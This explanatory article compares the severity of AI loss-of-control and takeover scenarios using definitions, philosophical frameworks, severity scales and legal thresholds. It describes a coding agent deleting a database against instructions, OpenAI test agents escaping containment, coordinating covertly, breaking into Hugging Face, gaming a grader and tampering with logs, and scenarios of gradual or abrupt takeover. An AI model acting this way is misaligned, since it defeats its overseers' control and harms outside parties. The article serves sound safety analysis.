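# How harmful different AI takeover and loss-of-control scenarios would be

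## What is being compared: control, deaths and the long-run future

AI loss of control is a hypothetical outcome in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people cannot regain control without great sacrifice, if at all. An AI takeover is a more extreme outcome in which AI systems come to hold effectively all power. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the concern in the early decades of computing, and recent progress in general-purpose AI (systems that handle many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing and running software) has revived it. Some researchers think such outcomes are implausible, and those who take them seriously disagree about how bad they would be. Some expect human extinction, some expect many deaths but also many survivors, and others expect people to live on, perhaps in comfort, with no say in what happens to the world.

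That disagreement is partly about facts about future AI systems and partly about what "loss of control" means. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) observes that the concerns described by the term range from present-day risks to existential ones. Someone thinking of a disobedient coding assistant and someone thinking of the end of human history can argue about how harmful loss of control would be without disagreeing about any actual event.

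### Two official definitions of loss of control

Two definitions have more authority than the rest because large groups of experts and officials worked them out together. One is in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from a panel representing more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Bengio and colleagues treat the unwanted behaviour of present systems separately, as a problem of reliability. They concentrate on active loss of control, where AI systems themselves undermine human control, and set aside passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control wears away.

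The other definition comes from the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models can rely on the Code's safety chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The chapter, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that signatories must consider. One is loss of control, defined as risks from humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a ...".

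These definitions classify some cases differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a real case in which a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision) wiped an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The event fits the EU's definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not the safety report's, because regaining control was simple. Losing the data permanently would not have changed this, since permanent damage is different from a permanent inability to stop the agent. An AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test also fits the EU's definition but not the safety report's.

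Stix and colleagues used the 2025 edition of the safety report, which referred to "no clear path to regaining control". They pointed out that this wording left it unclear whether a case counts as loss of control if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty. Under the 2026 wording, such cases count, but the deleted database still does not.

The EU definition is also narrower in practice than its wording suggests, because it falls under the legal concept of systemic risk. The Code gives systemic risk three essential features: the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can spread at scale. Difficulty of reversal is only a contributing feature. One deleted database therefore fits the wording on loss of control but would hardly be a systemic risk by itself. A tendency to delete databases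 might be one if thousands of firms used the model.

Other legal texts define loss of control more broadly still. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the United States in 2025 begins its list of loss-of-control scenarios with an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Car engineers already use the term broadly, for a vehicle that turns off the path its driver intended, and the driver usually recovers. How severe loss of control is depends on the definition. In the wide sense, it has already happened many times and has mostly been a nuisance. Arguments about catastrophe nearly always concern loss of control in the narrow sense, which might end in extinction, and smaller events serve in those arguments as evidence about what may follow. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues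 (2026), for example, treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control.

Both official definitions concern whether people control the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses what people care about. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on who has it and at what level. For example, a town can lose control of its food supply while its country remains well in control. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when the AI systems that run the supply chain fail and nobody is in control. This helps distinguish loss of control from takeover, which requires someone or something to gain control.

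### Misalignment, takeover and disempowerment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that seriously conflict with what its developer intended. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users or society, and describe two ways misalignment can arise. Sometimes the goal people give a system is a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing their evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. In other cases the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

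Misalignment alone need not hurt anyone, as the coin agent shows. Loss of control doesn't strictly require misalignment, since a person could build or instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free. An AI takeover does require misalignment. It happens when misaligned AI systems come to hold effectively all power by means other than deals with people that the AI systems largely keep. The definition excludes power gained through such deals because the harm would depend on their terms, which would complicate every comparison. It also excludes a dictator seizing the world with AI systems that do exactly as he says, because he would hold the power, though the result might be just as dreadful.

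Disempowerment is an outcome in which people no longer have a meaningful say over their own future. The philosopher Adam Bales has analysed what this loss consists of. It can result from a seizure of power or from gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government until human wishes no longer count for much. Disempowerment can range from a non-lethal takeover, which leaves most people alive, to extinction, which is included because the dead have no say either.

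### Three questions inside "how bad"

How bad an AI takeover or loss of control would be depends on three things. The first is who holds power once events have settled, and for how long. The second is how many of the people now alive die, and how the others live. The third is how good or bad the long-run future is, counting everything that happens over the thousands or millions of years that follow. Four hypothetical outcomes show that a scenario can be very bad in one of these respects and much less bad in another.

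| Outcome | Power | People now alive | Long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident: AI agents disrupt several power grids until engineers shut them down | People keep it, apart from two weeks on some networks | 10,000 die | Much as it would have been |
| Takeover that spares people | AI systems hold it for good | Nobody dies; people live comfortably on Earth | Nearly empty of value: the AI systems use the rest of space for pointless ends |
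| Extinction | AI systems hold it for good | Everyone dies | Nearly empty of value, for the same reason |
| Lasting mass suffering | AI systems hold it for good | Nobody dies; the AI systems leave people alone | Far worse than empty: the AI systems create vast numbers of minds that suffer |

Measured by loss of control, the contained incident is the mildest outcome and the other three tie. Measured by deaths among people now alive, the incident is only the third mildest, because two of the takeovers kill nobody. Extinction kills about eight billion more people than the takeover that spares everyone, but the two are almost equally bad for the long-run future. The outcome with lasting mass suffering kills nobody now alive, but it is by far the worst for the long-run future. It is an example of a suffering risk, the risk of suffering on a vastly larger scale than any so far.

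These cases are designed to separate the questions, but in reality the answers would probably be correlated to some extent. AI systems that filled the future with suffering might well start with the people alive at the time. Survivors who kept some influence might steer the future somewhere better. A future without humans could also have some value if the lives of the AI systems that inherit it do. But each of these is a claim about what would happen, and needs its own argument. Someone who says that a takeover "would not be so bad because most people would survive" has answered only one of the three questions, the one about people now alive.

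Who holds power may matter even if everybody is well and the future is good. Many people would say that governing themselves is worth something in its own right. Power also matters for a practical reason, because people who live comfortably without it depend on the goodwill, or at least the indifference, of whoever has it, and can do nothing if that changes.

### Scope, severity and existential catastrophe

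Philosophers developed much of the vocabulary for such comparisons before the current debate about AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk (personal, local or global). Intensity is how badly each member of the group is affected, and is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. An adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

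Bostrom's classification depends mostly on whether the harm is permanent. He classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade as endurable for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover, even though it would be terminal for many of its victims. An AI takeover that people managed to reverse after ten years would also count as endurable, even if it had killed hundreds of millions.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the grid. It added two steps to scope: trans-generational, for harm to numerous generations, and pan-generational, for harm to all or almost all future ones. Severity now ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life. A fatal car crash and a genocide are both crushing, but the crash is personal in scope and the genocide is local. Existential risks are those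 that are at least pan-generational and at least crushing. The grid also has "cosmic" in brackets beyond the end of the scope axis and "hellish" beyond the end of the severity axis, which leaves room for outcomes worse than the loss of everything. Newer scales for AI incidents, such as that of Stix and colleagues, also plot events on two axes.

Bostrom's case for giving the future so much weight draws on a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, with perhaps a billion years of habitable Earth ahead of them. Most people judge the reverse. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people would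 otherwise have lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, extinction would prevent 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. If one counts space settlement and minds that run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience.

The conclusion depends on assumptions that Bostrom states: lives usually have positive value, their value adds up, and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone who rejects the last assumption and counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway has no reason to count 10<sup>16</sup> lives that never begin. For that person, going from 99 to 100 per cent of people killed means about 80 million more deaths, which is terrible but a much smaller loss than the first 99 per cent. The same assumption affects comparisons between AI outcomes. On Bostrom's accounting,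 a takeover that spares everyone may be nearly as great a loss as one that kills everyone, but if only present people count, the one that kills everyone is far worse.

An existential catastrophe, then, is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is one kind. Bostrom's paper of 2013 has four classes, which turn on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible:

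- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives and never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there "in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and then ruins them for good.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, offered a simpler division into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive, but civilisation has fallen everywhere and they can never rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation remains but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. A non-lethal takeover that nobody can undo would be a dystopia in Ord's scheme, even if people are well fed. In Bostrom's scheme it is closest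 to flawed realisation, since the technology may be very advanced yet achieve almost nothing of value.

Bostrom's scheme is awkward to apply when AI is the cause. He defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so that humanity would not count as extinct if its descendants changed themselves through technology. Read literally, this definition might include AI systems, since they also originate on Earth. A takeover that killed every human being but led to a flourishing machine civilisation would then not obviously be an existential catastrophe.

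## Scales that rank loss-of-control events

Bostrom designed his grid for outcomes as large as the end of humanity. An official deciding how seriously to take an incident, or how much to spend preparing for one, needs finer distinctions among smaller events. Between November 2025 and May 2026, researchers proposed three scales for loss-of-control events. Lawmakers and AI companies have meanwhile set their own thresholds, measured in deaths and dollars. These scales measure different things, so the July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems ranks near the bottom of one scale and arguably near the top of another.

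### The Apollo scale, from inconvenience to extinction

Because the official definitions disagree, Stix and colleagues looked at the scenarios people describe in writing about loss of control. They read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and picked out the passages that explain how a bad outcome would happen, either as a story or as a detailed argument. They kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions, including the two official ones and the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Only 12 of the 40 were specific enough to put a price on.

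The scale has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which requires stopping both the AI system and anything it has already set going, such as an epidemic. Persistence doesn't include the difficulty of repairing the damage afterwards. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to halting a row of dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

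They use economic cost to measure both axes. Larger disasters generally cost more than smaller ones, and Stix and colleagues cite evidence that long blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than short ones. To fit very different costs on one graph, they convert dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. The score is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the cost in dollars, divided by the logarithm of 550 trillion (about 14.74), so every tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points. A cost of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of about 9.15 and scores 62, and a cost of $30 billion has a logarithm of about 10.48 and scores 71.

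The scale's lower boundary, a score of 62, comes from American disaster planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set the losses at which different events become a national matter, such as $100 million for a flood or hurricane and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion figure and adjusted it for inflation. They call any event below the boundary a Deviation, meaning it does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control covers events of the greatest possible severity and permanence, above all human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios, 8 are Bounded and 4 are Strict.

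The prices come from comparisons with past disasters and from rough arithmetic. The scores in the last column follow from the formula.

| Scenario | Basis of the price | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks financial systems and steals billions | The scenario's own wording | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | One more American adult in a hundred has an anxiety disorder; a year's medical costs | $6.3 billion | 66 |
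| AI systems that run power grids cause blackouts | 5–15% of American and EU electricity demand goes unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI systems set off a conflict in Asia | Lost trade in a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks | A severe hurricane hits the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
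| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an automated economy they no longer control | The first three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI system releases a lethal virus | 25–35% of the world's people die | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | The value of all lives, averaged with the world's total wealth | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

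(Stix and colleagues give $30 billion as the bottom of the range in one place, but they price the theft, their cheapest scenario, at $3 billion.)

Events with very different death tolls get similar scores at the upper end of the scale. A virus that kills between 2 and 2.8 billion people counts as Bounded and scores only six points more than a pandemic like Covid-19. This is partly because the scale is logarithmic and partly because it places a low dollar value on each life. Stix and colleagues follow the legal scholar Richard Posner in counting each death as a loss of $50,000, whereas American regulators generally use figures above $10 million. At $10 million a death, an event that killed 55 million people would already score 100.

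A more basic problem is that each scenario has only one cost estimate, which determines its position on both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues explain that the literature has too little on persistence to estimate it separately, and they think the two values are close to equivalent for these 12 cases. But some of the estimates don't cover the full duration of the harm. The automated economy scenario describes decades of dislocation, while its estimate covers three years. The estimate for the email assistant covers one year, though in the scenario people take years to notice the problem. A scale with two independent axes would also distinguish an attack that is over in a day from a fraud that costs the same amount over 30 years because nobody can stop it.

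The scale also leaves out disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues consider out of scope because it is so uncertain. But two of their four extinction scenarios are arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI may permanently disempower humanity and thinks extinction is the most likely form this would take. Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, calls extinction one salient route to disempowerment.

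As a result, a permanent takeover that kills few people has no clear place on the scale. It belongs at the top according to the class descriptions, because Stix and colleagues draw their upper boundary where humanity loses control over its future absolutely. But its dollar cost could place it almost anywhere. If nobody dies, the value of lost lives is zero. Whether the world's wealth, which they value at $487 trillion, counts as lost depends on how one treats people who still live in their houses but no longer decide anything. The scale therefore can't settle how bad a non-lethal takeover would be compared with extinction, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

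Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that none of the boundaries is exact, that the upper one is only illustrative, and that cost may not be the perfect measure. They suggest that later work could score effects on health or wellbeing instead. They also note that extinction is unusually easy to price, so it may be overrepresented among the 12. The eight-to-four split is not evidence of how likely each class is, and they don't claim that it is.

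One of their conclusions is poorly supported. They infer that "loss of control" does not refer to events like those already happening, because no priced scenario fell below $1.4 billion. But they had chosen works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and someone writing such a work has little reason to describe a deleted database. The absence of small events is therefore better explained by the kind of work they chose than by the meaning of the term.

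### What it would take to regain control

Another way to rank events is by what people would have to do to end them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and bases its taxonomy on that distinction. Extremely costly cases call for a plan to contain the AI system, remove the threat and recover. If regaining control is impossible, no such plan will help, and people can only make these cases less likely by strengthening infrastructure and institutions beforehand.

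This makes room for permanent non-lethal takeovers, which have no place on the Apollo scale. Gruetzemacher notes that cases where recovery is impossible need not end in extinction or even catastrophe. They might also lead to a dystopia or a world in which humanity is marginal, and either would last indefinitely. But he doesn't rank these outcomes against each other. His severity classes apply only to cases where recovery is possible, so the taxonomy gives the least detail about the cases with the highest stakes.

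He divides the recoverable cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Accidental loss of control, which includes gradual disempowerment, results from how systems and institutions interact. For example, many AI agents might interact faster than anyone can supervise, or compete for electricity or money until they exhaust the supply.

An accidental cascade and an adversary call for different responses. A cascade tends to stop once something breaks the connections between the systems, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which act at once and reset easily. Because an adversary adapts, he recommends a ladder of increasingly drastic measures against one, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Each step would stay in force until people had verified that the danger was over.

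Three severity classes determine how drastic the measures should be:

| Class | The incident justifies | Against an adversarial system | Against an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
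| 2 | A widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across many countries at once |

The classes draw attention to the harm people would do to themselves to regain control, which is easy to overlook. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and he would reserve them for cases where disempowerment is imminent. Even after such measures, an adversarial system could return from dormant copies once people restored the power, so he treats removing the threat as a separate step after containment. An estimate of the harm from a failed takeover would have to include the harm caused by defeating it, which might exceed anything the AI system did directly.

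The classes are close to circular as a measure of severity, though. An incident belongs to Class 2 if it is bad enough to justify an emergency shutdown, but an official needs to know how bad the incident is to decide whether to order the shutdown. Class 0 is also hard to reconcile with the definition, because it includes incidents that a developer can easily stop without outside help, and regaining control of those is not extremely costly.

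### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took its scale from intelligence work, where analysts list the signs that would come before an attack and raise the alarm as the signs appear. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method with seven signs:

- scheming, which means secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate;
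- deceiving people;
- manipulating them;
- resisting shutdown or replacement;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- goal misgeneralisation, the failure of the coin-collecting agent described earlier;
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

They then define a baseline and five warning levels:

- Level 0: nobody has observed any of the signs.
- Level 1: the signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
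- Level 2: there are isolated incidents in systems that people actually use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern, two or more signs occur together, or the signs become more frequent or sophisticated.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more signs converge in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred. Alternatively, systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms.
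- Level 5: the mechanisms of control have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and people, economies and national security suffer harm on a large scale.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call these severity levels, but up to Level 3 they measure only how much evidence has accumulated. Thousands of chatbots telling the same trivial lie could reach Level 3 without leaving anybody worse off. Harm first counts at Level 4, and its size matters only at Level 5. The British terrorism threat levels, one of the scales they modeled theirs on, similarly rate how likely an attack is, not how many people it would kill.

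This kind of scale is useful if loss of control builds up slowly, as the institute's working group thinks it may. It would be less useful if a capable system hid its aims until it could win, since the level might stay low and then jump to 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that such systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. They take no position on the current level.

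### Whose control, and over what

A single score doesn't show who has lost control. Chin and colleagues, who define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, give the example of a lorry driver who steals the goods he is supposed to deliver. The driver is in control throughout, but the delivery company has lost control of at least this delivery. It may still control the rest of its business, because it can write off the lorry and hire someone else.

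On their account, to keep the damage at the lower level, the company must be able to notice what has happened, decide what to do and act in time. It must also have enough capacity to absorb the disturbance and be able to replace a goal that no longer makes sense. Chin and colleagues point out that many small disturbances can overwhelm a system that could handle any one of them. A defence that can shoot down one missile may fail against a thousand, and so may a security team facing a thousand AI agents.

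This suggests another way to rank events, by the highest level at which people lose control. A firm may lose control of one agent or of its whole network. A country may lose control of its power supply, and humanity may lose control of its future. This ranking would often agree with a ranking by cost, but not always. An AI system that quietly came to determine a government's decisions might break nothing and cost nothing for years, even though the citizens had lost control at a very high level. The non-lethal takeover therefore ranks near the top, as it should if power matters in its own right. But the approach of Chin and colleagues provides no units, so we can't use it to decide which of two blackouts is worse if they leave equally large countries without power.

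### Deaths and dollars in laws and company policies

Lawmakers need thresholds that a court can apply, so they use casualties and financial losses. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act comparable to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

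New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, closer to California's law.

Companies have set much higher thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used the same orders of magnitude to define a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's framework bases its thresholds on what a model can do, such as undermining human control, and gives no number of victims.

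On the Apollo scale, $1 billion scores 61, just under the lower boundary, while $100 billion scores 75. The deaths fit less well. At $50,000 each, 50 deaths come to $2.5 million, which scores 43, yet California sets them alongside a loss of $1 billion. Equating California's two limits would value each life at about $20 million, 400 times the figure that Stix and colleagues use. The legislators probably had no exchange rate in mind, but the comparison shows how much a ranking that combines deaths and money depends on the dollar value given to a life.

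The numbers also serve different purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a large developer must assess and plan for. The law's threshold for reporting incidents is much lower, and a loss of control meets it by causing a single death or bodily injury. OpenAI's definition determines which capabilities need special safeguards before any incident occurs. None of these thresholds defines when a government should treat an event as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for that, and no consistent approach to escalation in the frameworks that companies had published. The three scales above are proposals by researchers and have no official standing.

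The thresholds don't include power either. California's law mentions evasion of human control, but only as a cause of deaths, injuries or lost property. An AI system that gained lasting influence over a state without hurting anyone or destroying anything would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The best-documented test of these scales so far is an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models were in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then parts of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

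OpenAI invited three outside investigators to examine how the agents had behaved, two from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

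The known harm was to computer systems and the privacy of their data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents got into other companies' environments. There are no reports of deaths or injuries.

How long containment took depends on when the count starts. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably behind it. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. So Hugging Face had taken a step to contain the attack before OpenAI knew whose attack it was. The delay is longer if counted from the first missed warning signs, which Axios reports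 came weeks earlier.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. According to early accounts, they were looking for the test answers. OpenAI said that the agents had no malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In a short summary of the later investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the program that marks the test to accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues concluded, however, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this program worked, not to steal an answer key.

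That motive probably limited the damage, since an agent trying to get a high score gains nothing from wrecking another company's servers. But it also gave the agents no reason to respect the company's property, and it is unclear what they would have done if more destructive actions had promised a higher score. The Decoder reports that METR's list of questions for future investigations includes whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances. The finding about motive is also provisional because it came after six days of work, and especially because the agents had tried to alter records.

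On the Apollo scale the break-in is a Deviation. It would count as Bounded only if it had cost $1.4 billion, and nothing in the public accounts suggests a loss of that size. Even a $100 million loss would score only 54. Persistence would score higher if it could be scored separately, since hundreds of agents cooperated for days and their developer took a week after the attack ended to realise that the agents were its own. Because the scale uses one dollar figure for both axes, the small financial loss makes the event look easy to contain.

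In Gruetzemacher's taxonomy, the break-in falls short of loss of control in the strict sense, because regaining control was not extremely costly. The closest class is Class 0, where targeted measures suffice. It is harder to say whether the break-in was adversarial or accidental. The agents hid what they were doing and worked around restrictions, as an adversary would. He calls this kind of system a "nuisance rogue", one that acts against its overseers and could do serious harm but is not capable or well placed enough to be very hard to contain. But he also gives agents that begin to coordinate without anyone planning it as an example of an accident. If it was an accident, a circuit breaker that cut the agents off from each other might have ended the attack, whereas an adversary would require the slower work of verifying that nothing remained.

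The warning levels produce the most alarming rating, but also the least certain one. The incident meets the alternative criterion for Level 4 because the attack combined deception, concealment and unauthorized access to resources, and the agents undermined the mechanisms meant to contain them. It meets this criterion even though the harm was modest and incidents of this kind were not widespread. One could argue for Level 1 because the agents were in a test and not in a product, but the attack reached a real company, so it was hardly confined to a controlled setting. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot, possibly the last.

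Chin and colleagues' approach would be to ask who lost control. OpenAI lost control of its test and of part of its network, but it could still stop the agents once it knew about them. Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems for a few days, though it had done nothing to cause this. Neither company lost the ability to run its business, and no government or public lost control of anything.

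The break-in also falls far below the legal and corporate thresholds for catastrophe. It might still be a reportable incident under California's law, which covers more than injuries. A developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking, not their honesty. It is harder to judge whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk, since the law sets no numerical threshold.

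## Sudden, gradual and partial takeovers

No complete AI takeover has happened, so researchers cannot measure the harm from recorded deaths and financial losses. Instead, they write scenarios of how one might unfold and sort them by how fast power changes hands, whether one AI system or many take it, whether people notice, whether anyone uses force, and whether people could still reverse course. These differences affect how bad a takeover would be, but gradual takeovers are not always milder than sudden ones, and some gradual scenarios end with everyone dead.

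### Christiano's slow and abrupt failures

For years, the standard story of AI takeover was the one most readers remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and takes over a world much like today's. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought failure would probably look different, and described two other ways it could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019).

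His slow failure begins with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Trial and error requires a score, and it is easier to measure reported crimes than actual ones, or someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. As AI systems improve, they raise the scores in ways nobody intended. Automated policing reduces complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has some effect on the world. For a while people choose better measures, but eventually this also becomes too complicated for them and they leave it to AI systems. Human intentions end up as one weak influence among many, but there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

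The abrupt failure begins in training, which favors AI systems that perform well. A system that wanted influence would perform well because doing so would help it gain more. Such systems stay useful and look harmless until society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. People couldn't rebuild as they would after an ordinary disaster, because the influence-seeking systems would be too sophisticated to remove. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. Their attempts to respond fail for the same reason.

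In the discussion below the post, Christiano wrote that he expected a takeover by robots to follow the slow failure fairly soon, perhaps after about a year. He concentrated on the slow phase because it was the last period in which people could have changed the outcome. His phrase for it, "going out with a whimper", therefore describes how people lose their influence better than what happens to them afterwards.

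### What each feature implies for severity

The speed of a takeover mainly determines how much warning people get. In a fast takeover they have no time to correct a dangerous system, so these scenarios assume very capable AI. Slow scenarios assume a poor human response, in which people go on using dangerous systems for years. The usual explanation is that companies and states fear falling behind their rivals.

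Speed is a much weaker guide to how many people would die. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described a fast and a slow scenario that end in much the same way. In both, AI systems run whole industries and aim only to produce as much as possible. In the fast one, many people get free housing and food in the first year. By the second year they depend on a machine economy too well defended to stop, and it gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. The systems' aims matter more here than the speed. Christiano's slow failure is milder because its systems still pursue measures such as reported life satisfaction, and it would be hard to keep mass death from showing up in those measures.

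If one system takes over, its aims determine what happens to everyone. If several do, they might bargain or fight, and people could benefit from being useful to one side or be killed in the fighting. But many agents can act as a single side, as the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face did.

Having several centres of power also makes a partial takeover possible. In his replies to Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman described a scenario in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control, and both kinds of state continue to exist from then on. Well over a billion people would lose all political power, but humanity would keep control of part of the future. This isn't a full AI takeover on the definition used here, and whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on how large a part the human-run states keep. Shulman thought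 this outcome was possible but expected one extreme or the other.

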